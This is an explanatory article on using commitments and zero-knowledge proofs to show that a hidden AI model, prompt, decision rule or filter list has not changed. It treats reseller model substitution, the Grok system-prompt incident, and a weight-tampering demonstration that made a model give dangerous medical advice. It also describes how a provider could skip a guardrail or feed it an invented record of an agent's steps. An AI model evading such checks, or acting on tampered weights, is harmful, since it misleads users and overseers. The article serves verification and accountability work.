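# Zero-knowledge proofs that an AI system's hidden rules or weights are unchanged

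## Why would anyone need to prove that a secret AI system has not changed?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since the 1980s and have recently begun applying them to artificial intelligence. Companies usually keep the inner workings of their AI systems secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can still show that a particular output came from one fixed version of those workings, such as the version an inspector examined last month, without revealing anything about them to the people who check the proof.

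The provider is the company that runs the system and produces the proofs. A verifier is anyone who checks a proof, whether a customer, auditor, regulator or member of the public. The artefact is what the provider claims to have left unchanged. It may be a set of decision rules, a filter list, a prompt, or a file of weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its behaviour.

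Users of a hosted AI system need such a proof because they see only the system's output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, observes that a language model's customer cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that the provider might skip layers, truncate the context window, use a cheaper hidden prompt, or return a stored answer to someone else's similar question. Each of these changes saves the provider money, and a single reply looks much the same with or without it.

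An auditor can get some statistical evidence of whether a model has been replaced by sending prompts and comparing the replies with those of the genuine model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), such an audit flagged a replaced base model 78% of the time. It also flagged the genuine model 8% of the time when the sampling settings were slightly different. But the audit needs many replies, and it yields only a probability about the service as a whole, so it can't show which model produced any one answer.

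A provider could show that its system has not changed by publishing the rules or weights, since anyone could then rerun the computation. Providers refuse because weights are trade secrets and expensive to train; *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) cites 40 million dollars for GPT-4. Publishing a fraud filter would also show fraudsters what to avoid. A signed declaration from the provider does not help much either, because the provider's honesty is in doubt, as Song notes.

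### Four cases

The simplest reason is that a customer may pay for one model and get a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They traced 17 of these services in 187 academic papers and audited three closely. Of the 24 endpoints (model offerings) they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares the answers to chosen prompts with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic, that an unstable service can also give worse answers, and that none of this establishes that an operator meant to deceive. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a kind of cheating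 that is even harder to detect, in which an endpoint sends only a small random share of requests to a cheaper model. Most replies are then genuine, and the operator still saves money.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* explains that an outside group that tests a model and publishes its findings currently has no way to confirm that the developer serves the public the same model under that name. The article covers FlashProve, a proof system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released as a research prototype in November 2026. Sanjaya and colleagues, discussing insurance claims, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, point out that a certificate of fairness or quality is worthless once somebody substitutes a different model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*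 (2026) reports that Anthropic also names support for regulators who require providers to serve only approved models as a use for FlashProve.

Suppose a lender scores applications with a secret formula and turns somebody down. The applicant may suspect that an employee raised the threshold for this one application, or wrote the rule after reading it. A statistical audit can't settle this, because the applicant has only one decision to examine. Evidence that the rule existed before the application arrived, and that the same rule decided everyone else's, would help. The applicant doesn't need to see the formula to check either point. Many such secret rules are quite small by the standards of modern AI. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) deals with boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many short chains of yes-or-no questions, and reports that these models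 are widely used in finance and healthcare.

In the last case, the provider is itself the victim. In the early hours of May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before each conversation. Grok then began producing claims about "white genocide". xAI called the change unauthorised, and The Decoder reported that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and, according to NDTV, to stop employees from altering them without review. Publishing the prompts is an improvement, but it does not by itself show that the running system uses them.

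Weights can also be tampered with. In a demonstration, the security firm Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights in the memory of the machine running it, and the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute and the user would have noticed nothing, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack requires network access to particular management chips, with certain protections switched off, and Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections block it. Developers themselves take the possibility of tampering seriously. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists protection against insiders and tampering among developers' reasons for wanting verifiable outputs. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier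 Safety Roadmap* that it has a prototype running on its production systems that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. During this work, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and this has already revealed one rare and harmless fault.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function is a fixed, public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, usually 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a hash that looks unrelated. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

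A provider could therefore publish the hash of its artefact. This is enough for openly available weights. The commitment in Solberg's proof system, Sable, is a hash that anyone can recompute from the public file. But a published hash can reveal a secret rule. If the rule refuses applicants whose income falls below some round number, an outsider can write out the rule with each plausible number, hash every version, and see which hash matches the published one.

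The remedy is to mix in a long random number. A commitment to a message *m* is a value *c* = Com(*m*; *r*), where *r* is the random number, which stays secret. One way to compute *c* is to hash *r* and *m* together. The commitment is *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*, and *binding* if the provider can't later find a different message that fits the same *c*. People often compare a commitment to a letter in a sealed envelope on a table, which nobody can read and its writer can no longer change. The provider can open the commitment by revealing *m* and *r*, or use a zero-knowledge proof to establish facts about *m* while keeping both secret.

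### Proof without disclosure

For example, Anna has solved a newspaper sudoku and wants to convince Ben that it has a solution, without spoiling it for him. She lays a card on each of the 81 squares, face up where the newspaper prints a digit and face down everywhere else. Ben picks any row, column or three-by-three box, gathers its nine cards, shuffles them and turns them all face up. He should find each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Then Anna lays the cards out again and Ben picks again.

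If the puzzle had no solution, every layout would break the rules in at least one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, so Ben would have at least a 1 in 27 chance of catching Anna in each round. After 400 rounds, the chance of a false claim going undetected is below one in a million. Ben still learns nothing about where the digits go, because he only ever sees the digits 1 to 9 in shuffled order, which he could have predicted beforehand.

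The claim that this puzzle has a solution is the *statement*, and both of them know it. The finished grid is the *witness*, the secret data that make the statement true. Melissaris and colleagues set out the properties that a proof system for machine learning should have:

- *Completeness*: a prover who has a real witness and follows the rules always passes.
- *Soundness*: nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability.
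- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is the one that Ben's case meets, namely that someone without the witness could have produced a record of the exchange that looks the same.

For an AI system, the statement consists of the published commitment *C*, a request *q* and an output *y*. The witness consists of the weights *W*, the random number *r* and the intermediate values of the computation. The proof shows that *C* = Com(*W*; *r*) and *y* = *F*(*W*, *q*), where *F* is the procedure for running the model.

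Melissaris and colleagues require a stronger form of soundness, *knowledge soundness*, under which a prover who passes must possess a witness, here a file that fits the commitment and gives the stated output. Proving only that some fitting file exists would show almost nothing, because a commitment is far shorter than a file of weights, so a vast number of possible files fit it, even though nobody can find two of them. If the provider must hold the file, binding implies that it is the one the provider committed to at the start.

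### Making the proof short

Modern proof systems check a neural network by translating its computation into arithmetic in a *finite field*, which is more practical than four hundred rounds of cards. The field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, for some prime *p*. You add and multiply as usual, then keep only the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *p* = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2 and 5 × 4 gives 6. Division works too (3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 leaves a remainder of 3), and nothing needs rounding. Sable uses the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, a little over two billion.

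Fields allow very efficient checks. Two lists of a million field elements each can be treated as the coefficients of two polynomials. If the lists differ anywhere, the polynomials can have the same value at fewer than a million of the two billion possible points, so comparing them at one random point exposes the difference more than 99.9% of the time. Using more points or a larger field makes the remaining error as small as one likes. A proof is *succinct* when techniques like this make it much shorter than the computation it covers, and make checking it much quicker than redoing that computation.

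A proof is *non-interactive* when it consists of a single message that anyone can check later. Ben's only role in choosing the cards was to pick at random once they were on the table, and a hash function can do that instead. The prover commits to its values, hashes everything it has committed to, and derives the next random choice from the hash. It can't know the choice before it has fixed the values, and any verifier can repeat the hashing. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transform. A dishonest prover could still try different values until some produced a favorable hash, so designers have to account for this. Song allows the provider 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and still limits the chance that any response outside the published tolerances is accepted to 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

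Two kinds of zero-knowledge proof recur in this field. A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is short, quick to check and requires no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. A zkSTARK (zero-knowledge scalable transparent argument of knowledge) relies on hash functions and needs no secret setup, but is larger than a zkSNARK.

### From commitment to checked proof

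Put together, the procedure has four steps.

1. **Commit.** The provider computes a commitment to the artefact and publishes it. Song's version covers the hidden prompts, the number formats and the sampling rule as well as the weights.
2. **Serve.** The provider runs the system and answers requests. In Song's design the serving software runs as it normally would, and small additions record intermediate values for later use.
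3. **Prove.** From the request, the output and the secret artefact, the provider generates a proof. FlashProve's design attaches one to each answer, as Infobae describes it, while FlashProve-Next produces them in the background after the answer has gone out.
4. **Check.** The verifier runs a public program on the commitment, the request, the output and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects. The verifier needs neither the weights nor the hardware to run the model.

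The people in the four cases would each use a different commitment in the last step. The reseller's customer wants the one published by the model's developer, since the reseller could commit to the cheap model. The evaluator keeps the commitment to the model it tested and compares it with the public service's commitment. The refused applicant needs a commitment dated before the application, and needs to know that other applicants received the same one. The provider that worries about its own servers should keep its copy of the commitment somewhere an intruder on those servers can't reach.

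## What does a proof of "unchanged" actually state?

A provider that calls its system unchanged may be making any of three claims:

- *Possession*: the provider still holds the artefact it committed to.
- *Origin*: this particular output came from the committed artefact.
- *Coverage*: every output over some period came from the committed artefact.

People often confuse possession, origin and coverage. A lender could prove possession of its approved scoring formula every morning and use a different formula for the rest of the day, because the proof only requires that the approved file be stored somewhere. If the lender proves origin for one refusal, the approved formula does refuse that applicant, but the next applicant may have been scored with another formula. A regulator usually wants coverage, which no single proof of origin provides.

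### The formal relation

Cryptographers pin down what a proof establishes by writing a *relation*, a condition that links public values to secret ones. For origin, the public values are the program *A* that runs the artefact, the input *x*, the output *y* and the commitment *C*. The secret values are the artefact *W* and the commitment's random number *s*, called the *salt*. The prover shows that it knows *W* and *s* such that

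Commit(*W*, *s*) = *C* and *A*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

Suppose the lender's secret is a cutoff of 660, and an applicant has a credit score of 640. Then *W* is 660, *x* is 640, *A* is the public instruction "approve if *x* is at least *W*", and *y* is a refusal.

The proof needs both conditions. Without the condition on *C*, the lender could prove only that some cutoff refuses this applicant, which is already known. Without the condition on *y*, the lender would prove only that it possesses the committed *W*. Both conditions must also use the same *W*, or the lender could open the commitment with 660 and do the calculation with 700. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) handles this by computing the hash of the weights inside the same proof as the model's operations.

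The verifier has to know *A* as well. The commitment fixes only *W*, so a provider that could choose *A* freely might write a program that ignores *W* whenever a certain customer calls. In South and colleagues' system, a setup step turns the model's structure into a circuit, the list of arithmetic conditions a proof must satisfy. A later proof counts only if it matches both that circuit and the weight hash.

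The relation doesn't specify a time or a machine. South and colleagues point out that a proof made after the fact shows that the provider has a model that can produce *y* from *x*, but not that it served that model at the time. This hardly matters for the lender, because the formula gives only one answer for each applicant. A language model that samples its words at random can give many answers to the same prompt, which leaves more room for cheating. Song's proofs likewise establish that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, and Song argues that producing such a record afterwards costs at least as much as running the model honestly. That should deter a provider that wants to save money, but it is less of a deterrent to one that wants a particular answer. Song notes that the design doesn't prevent a provider that has paid for the full computation from making small changes to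 the sampling.

For coverage, the provider would prove *A*(*W*, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*, with the same *C* throughout, using either *n* separate proofs or one combined proof. The difficulty is knowing *n*. If a lender decided 1,000 applications and gives the auditor 999 valid proofs, the missing one is probably the one the auditor should see, and the auditor can't tell from the other 999 that it exists. Evidence that the list is complete has to come from outside the proofs. For example, every applicant could insist on a proof, or an independent body could count the decisions. Checking a random sample gives only a probability. The same problem can arise within one reply, because a FlashProve proof covers only the token positions selected for checking, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

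### Why a published hash proves so little

If a provider posts only the hash of its file, without proofs, nothing connects the hash to any output. A lender could post the hash of its formula on Monday and use another formula on Tuesday, and the hash would still be correct for Monday's file. A hash alone therefore can't establish origin, or coverage, which depends on origin. It doesn't establish possession either, since anyone can copy a hash from someone else's website.

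A hash becomes useful once someone trustworthy sees the file. A court could order the lender to hand over the file, check that it matches the hash posted on Monday, and rerun the disputed application. That would settle the dispute, but the lender would have to disclose its formula to the court.

Hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement about the software it has loaded, has the same gap. The chip signs when the machine starts, before the weights are loaded. Tinfoil (2026) therefore has the chip attest both the expected hash of the weights and the code that checks the weights against that hash every time the machine reads them. Without that code, attesting the hash would do little to show that the machine is using the expected weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the condition Commit(*W*, *s*) = *C* serves the same purpose as the code.

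### 551 guesses

An outsider can also quickly recover a small rule from its plain hash. American credit scores commonly run from 300 to 850, so a lender's cutoff has 551 possible values. Someone who knows the wording of the rule except for that number needs to hash at most 551 guesses, which takes a laptop about a thousandth of a second.

A more complicated rule doesn't help much. Adding a minimum income with 200 plausible values and a maximum debt ratio with 100 gives 551 × 200 × 100 = 11,020,000 versions, which the same laptop can try in seconds.

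With a random 256-bit salt, the outsider has to guess the cutoff and the salt together, and the 551 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 6 × 10⁷⁹, are too many to search. Even a complete search would not identify the cutoff. A 256-bit hash has as many possible values as there are salts, so about 63% of the wrong cutoffs would also match the published value with at least one salt.

The salt has to be long and random. A 16-bit salt leaves about 36 million combinations to try, and a date used as the salt leaves far fewer. The lender also has to keep the salt safe, because without it the lender can't open the commitment or prove anything about it.

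One salt may not be enough if the artefact has several parts. Designers often commit to many values at once with a *Merkle tree*. They hash each value, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. To reveal one value and show that it belongs to the tree, the provider must also supply the hash next to it. If that is the hash of the cutoff, and the cutoff has no salt of its own, the outsider can again find the cutoff by trying 551 guesses. Song gives every entry its own salt in the tree that records a response's intermediate values.

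Nobody can guess billions of trained weights this way. But if a provider has quietly built its product on an openly available model, anyone can discover this from a plain hash of the weights by hashing the public files and comparing.

### What has to go into the commitment

A language model's output depends on more than its weights. Anything else that affects the output must be in the public input *x*, the public program *A* or the commitment. Otherwise, the prover can choose it freely, even after reading the request.

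If the commitment covers only the weights and not the hidden system prompt *p*, the provider proves only that it knows *W*, *s* and *some* prompt *p* such that *A*(*W*, *p*, *x*) = *y*. This proof is nearly worthless, because the provider could prove almost any *y* by using a prompt that tells the model to output it. The Grok incident of May 2025 was a change of prompt, so proofs that covered only the weights would still have passed.

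Song commits to many items for this reason. The table lists the main ones and what the provider could do if the commitment omitted each one.

| Item | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Serve a smaller or altered model |
| Number formats | Store the weights with fewer digits to save money |
| Model structure | Skip layers |
| Tokenizer and preprocessing | Feed the model something other than what the user wrote |
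| Templates and hidden prompts | Add or change instructions for one customer |
| Sampling rule and its key | Draw several answers and send the one it prefers |
| Stopping rules | Cut answers short |
| Error tolerances | Widen them until a cheaper model passes |

All of these except the weights are small, so each of Song's proofs can open them in full without revealing them to the verifier.

Designers can leave an item out of the commitment if it is public. South and colleagues assume a public tokenizer and start their proofs from the list of tokens, which works because the verifier can run the tokenizer on its own text and compare. The verifier could not check this step if the tokenizer were secret, so Song's proofs include it. The same applies to the model's architecture. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, so a description of the layers can be part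 of *A*. Song wants to keep the number and width of the layers secret, so they must be committed to.

The proof also needs to be tied to the current request. Otherwise, a provider could answer with a stored reply to an earlier request and attach the old proof, which would still be valid. In Song's design, the customer prevents this by sending a fresh random number with each request, which the proof has to include. If a second model rewrites the answer before the customer sees it, as a safety filter or a summariser might, that model needs its own commitment.

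### Who vouches for the commitment

The proof ties an output to *C*, but it can't establish that *C* belongs to the right model. The customer of a dishonest reseller, for example, needs a *reference commitment*, one that a trusted party vouches for as belonging to the approved version. Ticong notes of FlashProve that a customer who accepts the identifier only from the service under examination has no independent basis for identifying the model.

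The trusted party needs to know what it is vouching for. If the weights are public, it can compute the commitment itself. If they are secret, the provider can show it the artefact and the salt in confidence, and the trusted party can recompute *C* and then test the same file. A governing body could also collect commitments without seeing their contents. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this for an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. Developers would commit all their checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) to at least one independent body, along with the scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) and everything else used to run the model. Regulators would also have to approve each system before it was deployed, even inside the company. A body that has seen only the commitment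 can later confirm that a file is the same one, but it can't tell whether the file was any good.

The refused applicant can do without an approved version, since a reliably dated commitment is enough even if nobody ever inspected the rule.

### Logs and legitimate updates

Because providers have good reasons to change their systems, the sensible aim is to make every change visible rather than to ban changes. Each change produces a new commitment that looks unrelated to the old one, so an outsider comparing the two can't tell whether the provider corrected a typo or replaced the whole model.

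A public append-only log does this. The provider can add entries to it, but nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed. Each entry would hold a commitment, the time it takes effect, a version name and perhaps the signature of whoever approved it. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the top hash. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a given entry is there, and another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers already rely on such logs, in a scheme called Certificate Transparency, to catch fraudulent website certificates.

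To check an answer, the verifier finds the entry in force at the time of the request and tests the proof against that commitment. If a lender raises its cutoff for one afternoon and then restores it, it has to add two entries, and an applicant refused that afternoon has good reason to ask why. If the lender adds no entries, it can't produce a valid proof for any decision where the two cutoffs give different results.

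This can fail in two ways. If several versions count as current at once, the provider can read the application first and then choose the version that gives the answer it wants. To prevent this, the log should allow only one current version at a time, or the request should name the version. The operator might also show each applicant a different log, each consistent on its own but in conflict with the others. Independent observers can detect this by comparing the top hashes they receive.

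A new commitment doesn't always mean a new artefact, either. In FlashProve, one commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat the 39-minute setup, according to Infobae. A service with a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days for the same weights. The provider could show customers that the weights are the same with one more zero-knowledge proof, that it knows *W*, *s*₁ and *s*₂ such that Commit(*W*, *s*₁) = *C*₁ and Commit(*W*, *s*₂) = *C*₂. It could prove in the same way that two versions of a rule differ only in the cutoff. Song uses a commitment that doesn't need to be renewed, and treats when a provider updates its model as public.

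### Tying test results to a commitment

After a real update, the old test results may no longer apply. Even without an update, the public has to trust that the model the provider tested is the one it serves. South and colleagues worked out how to attach the results to a commitment. They had in mind something like the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. A vendor could give up some performance to tune a model to be safe and unbiased, report the excellent safety results, and then serve the untuned version.

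In this procedure, the provider runs the model on a public test set. For each question, it then produces a zkSNARK proving that the answer came from weights with the hash *H*(*W*), and it publishes these proofs with the score. Later, a user who has received an answer *y*\* to an input *x*\* can challenge the provider to prove that *y*\* came from weights with the same hash. If the provider succeeds, the published score applies to the model that can give that answer. Without this challenge, the score and its proofs would show only that some model achieves those results.

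The provider can publish the proofs as a simple bundle, with every answer visible. Outsiders can then calculate things the provider didn't report, such as whether a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does worse on some groups. Competitors can also train a copy of the model on the answers. To prevent that, the provider can wrap the bundle in a further proof that reveals only the score. This takes more computation and requires someone to audit the scoring code.

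South and colleagues tried the method on eight kinds of model. Each proof took 0.3 seconds for a tiny image classifier with 3,600 parameters, so a test of 10,000 images would take about 50 minutes. Their largest language model, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, needed a separate proof for every token, and each took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes). An answer of 100 tokens would have taken more than three days, unless several machines shared the work. In 2024, the method worked but was too slow for any commercial chatbot.

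FlashProve has since extended such proofs to an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, more than a million times as many as that nanoGPT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. According to Infobae, Anthropic says they could also be used to prove that a particular model carried out a security analysis.

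Organisers often keep test questions secret, because a model trained on them would score too well. The public then has to trust the organisers to check the questions, run the test and report the scores honestly. South and colleagues suggested publishing a hash of a secret test set. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues later used zero-knowledge proofs in *P4Bench* (ICML 2026) to let the public verify an evaluation while the test stays private.

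The weight hash that South and colleagues used leaves out hidden prompts, so a chatbot provider could run the published tests with one system prompt and serve customers with another without changing the hash. A commitment as broad as Song's would close that gap. No commercial service has yet publicly announced that it has adopted either approach. Anthropic describes the FlashProve code as an unmaintained research artefact and, as Ticong reports, has announced no plans to build it into its Claude services.

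## How can hidden decision rules and filters be proved unchanged?

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by Joshua Kroll and co-authors in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, sets out the idea of proving that a secret rule decided a case. They were concerned with decisions by tax offices, lenders and visa officials, and started from a legal principle they call procedural regularity, under which an authority should apply the same procedure to everyone and shouldn't design it to disadvantage a particular person. Software makes this hard to check. In many American jurisdictions, voting machines must be certified, yet officials have often run newer, uncertified software to get a bug fix or an extra feature. Often the software can't be published either, because a tax office has the same reason for secrecy as a company with a fraud filter.

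Kroll and co-authors propose that the authority make separate commitments to the decision policy, the data about a particular person, and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. The authority publishes the policy commitment before it knows whom it will judge, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. Outsiders can check the whole record without learning anyone's personal data, such as income, and see that every decision carries the same policy commitment. If someone contests a decision, a court can still order the authority to open the commitments.

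If an authority published commitments without proofs, it could publish a random string that it can't open, or destroy the key, and the court would know that it had misbehaved but not what it was hiding. Requiring a proof with every decision prevents this, because the authority needs the policy and the key to produce the proof.

### A loan decision, worked through

Suppose a lender looks at three numbers: years in the current job, savings measured in months of income, and missed payments. An applicant has six years in the job, four months of savings and one missed payment, or (6, 4, 1). The lender's secret weights are (3, 2, −5), and its secret threshold is 20. The score is

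3 × 6 + 2 × 4 − 5 × 1 = 18 + 8 − 5 = 21,

which is at least 20, so the lender approves the loan.

The lender has already published *C*, a salted commitment to the four secret numbers. The applicant knows *C*, the data (6, 4, 1) and the decision "approve". The proof shows that the lender knows weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, a threshold *T* and a salt *s* such that

Commit((*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, *T*), *s*) = *C* and 6*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ + *w*₃ ≥ *T*.

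The applicant doesn't learn the weights, the threshold or even the score of 21.

Additions and multiplications carry over directly into the finite-field arithmetic that proof systems use, but the comparison doesn't. Numbers in a finite field wrap around like the hours on a clock, so neither of two numbers is meaningfully larger. In Sable's field of 2,130,706,433 elements, 19 − 20 is 2,130,706,432.

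The lender therefore proves the comparison with a *range check*. It computes the difference *d* = 21 − 20 = 1 and shows that *d* is a small number that hasn't wrapped around from below zero. Suppose the public description of the scoring system limits each input to between 0 and 10, each weight to between −100 and 100, and the threshold to between −3,000 and 3,000. The score then lies between −3,000 and 3,000, and *d* lies between −6,000 and 6,000. If *d* is zero or more, it fits into 13 binary digits, which can represent every whole number from 0 to 8,191. If *d* is negative, it appears in the field as a number above two billion, which is too large to fit.

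So the lender supplies 13 secret digits, *b*₀ to *b*₁₂, and the proof checks that

*d* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 4,096*b*₁₂, and that *b*ᵢ × (*b*ᵢ − 1) = 0 for each digit.

The second condition forces every digit to be 0 or 1, because a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is zero. For *d* = 1, the first digit is 1 and the others are 0. With a score of 19, the lender would have to write 2,130,706,432 in 13 binary digits, which is impossible because the number is too large.

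The designer has to choose the number of digits carefully. With 31 digits, every element of the field would fit, including the one that stands for −1, so the lender could "prove" that any applicant had passed. The weights and the threshold also need range checks to enforce their limits, but the lender can do these once, when it publishes *C*.

To prove a refusal, the lender shows that the score is below *T*. An applicant with only three months of savings scores 19, so the lender shows that *T* − 1 − 19, which is 0, passes the same range check.

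This takes only a few sums and 13 small multiplications, so most of the prover's work is recomputing the commitment. The rule has only four secret numbers, which makes it far smaller than even the tiny image classifier that South and colleagues tested, so a lender could feasibly attach a proof to every decision.

### Fixed rules can still be unfair

A rule can be applied identically to everyone and still single somebody out. Kroll and co-authors give the example of a tax-audit formula that adds weight for one postal code, one gender and one birth month, a combination that may describe very few people. The tax office could still prove that it used the formula it had committed to.

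They suggest that the authority also prove facts about the policy itself. Suppose the lender's formula had a fourth input for gender, with a secret weight *w*₄. The lender could prove that this applicant would have received the same decision with the other gender entered. Or it could prove that *w*₄ = 0, which would establish this for every applicant. Another input, such as postal code, might still stand in for gender, and the lender would need a separate proof about that.

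Rules that involve chance need more care. The United States gives out 50,000 immigrant visas a year through a lottery, and an official who could rerun the draw until a friend won would never break the written rule, because it permits any result of a fair draw. Similar insider fraud has happened. A court convicted an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association who had installed software on the computer that ran the draws and used information from it to buy winning tickets. Kroll and co-authors propose that the software compute all its random choices from one short number, the *seed*. The seed would combine a number that the authority committed to long before with a number that each applicant supplies, so neither side could steer the result. Song leaves part of this problem unsolved for language models, because the provider contributes a fresh random number to each response and can try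 several until it gets an answer it likes.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies commitments and zkSNARKs to a case where a government keeps both its records and its rules for access to encrypted data secret. The public can check that the records obey the rules and that nobody has back-dated an entry. However, a secret rule that allowed everything would also pass this check, so somebody trustworthy has to read the rule, or the government has to prove something informative about its contents.

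### Secret lists of banned images

A filter list is also a decision rule, since the service blocks or reports whatever is on the list. The best-studied example is the detection of child sexual abuse material. Services compare users' images with a list of *perceptual hashes* of known illegal images. Unlike the hashes used in commitments, a perceptual hash is designed to change little or not at all when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. A service can't make this comparison on its own servers if messages are end-to-end encrypted, because only the sender and the recipient can read them.

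*Private hash matching* avoids this obstacle. The user's device and the server run a joint protocol that gives the service information only about matching images and reveals nothing about the list to the user. Apple proposed such a system for iCloud Photos in 2021 and was widely criticized. A main objection was that governments would press Apple to add other material to the list, such as political images, and users could not tell.

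A proof that the list hasn't changed would help little here, because the list has to grow as investigators find new images. Users need to know what sort of thing is on it. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three protocols that give the public some of this knowledge while keeping the list secret.

The first protocol proves that outside groups have approved the list. It uses a *threshold signature*, a digital signature that a set number of parties must produce together. If three of five child-safety organisations had to sign, a government would need to win over three of them to get a political image onto the list. The protocol can't show that the organisations did their work well, so the public still has to trust their judgment.

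The second proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list. A common way to prove absence from a secret list is to sort it before committing to it. If the committed list contains 12, 40 and 77, the server can show that 55 is missing by proving that 40 and 77 are neighbours and that 55 lies between them. Both comparisons are range checks like the lender's, and the zero-knowledge proof hides the 40 and the 77. A campaign group could ask for such a proof about its own poster. But each proof covers only the image asked about, so these proofs can't rule out political images that nobody thinks to check.

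The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn if the system has wrongly flagged their images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation under end-to-end encryption, explains that the protocol notifies everyone whose content matched, rightly or wrongly, after a delay. The delay gives investigators time to act. Unlike the other two protocols, this one exposes errors after they happen and doesn't depend on anyone knowing what is on the list.

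Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. They also say technology alone can't fully resolve either of the two main doubts about such systems, which concern the list and the software that applies it.

According to *SoK*, Bartusek and colleagues devised constructions that also let a service prove to everyone that its secret list has no more than a stated number of entries. Such a cap would make it harder to turn a narrow filter into general surveillance, though a single added entry can be enough to target one document.

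Few earlier designs had offered users anything like this. Of the systems that *SoK* reviewed, 82 required users to rely on a promise or on secret information held by the server. About half of these mentioned transparency, and only four proposed a concrete way to achieve it. Designs based on protected hardware often mentioned attestation, but with one exception, only the service could check the chip's statement, even though it is the users who have reason to be suspicious.

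### What happens when the check fails

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes that charities agree on a single list of illegal images, publish the top hash of a Merkle tree built from it, and tie every query to that hash, so that queries fail if someone has altered the database. An outside auditor would inspect the images behind the published hash. Such an audit currently faces legal barriers, which the paper describes as fairly easy to overcome.

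*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) lets each user's device do the checking. Organisations called curators decide what is harmful and sign the hash of each item. The messaging service, called the enforcer, disguises the hashes and sorts them into buckets by their first few bits. To check an item, a device uses the enforcer's help to disguise the item's hash without revealing it, then looks for the disguised hash in the right bucket. If the device finds a match, it checks the curators' signatures and a proof that the enforcer is applying the same list to every other device at that moment.

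If any of these checks fails, the device treats the item as harmless, so a service gains nothing by slipping in an unsigned entry or giving one user a special list. But an attacker who corrupts the list can switch the filter off. Verification times in the paper's benchmarks range from 69 microseconds to about 37 milliseconds, depending on the method and settings. The checks are this fast because they rely mostly on signatures and Merkle trees, and no one has to prove a long computation.

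### Guardrails and classifiers

A *guardrail* is software that screens what an AI system receives or produces. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who sells access to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, and who claims to run a public guardrail around it. The developer might carelessly or deliberately skip or weaken the guardrail. Anyone can read and test this guardrail, unlike the lender's secret rule, but the agent it screens is secret.

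If the guardrail only screens the final answer, a zero-knowledge proof can leave out the agent, because it doesn't matter where the draft answer came from as long as it went through the guardrail. The developer proves that it knows some draft *y* such that *g*(*x*, *y*) = *r*, where *g* is the guardrail, *x* is the request and *r* is the answer that the user sees. This could save a lot of computing if *g* is a short program and the agent contains a large neural network.

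However, the guardrail in that paper also moderates the agent's intermediate steps, so a developer could feed *g* an invented record of harmless steps while the real agent did something else. Preventing this would require the proof to cover the agent too, or the record to come from someone other than the developer.

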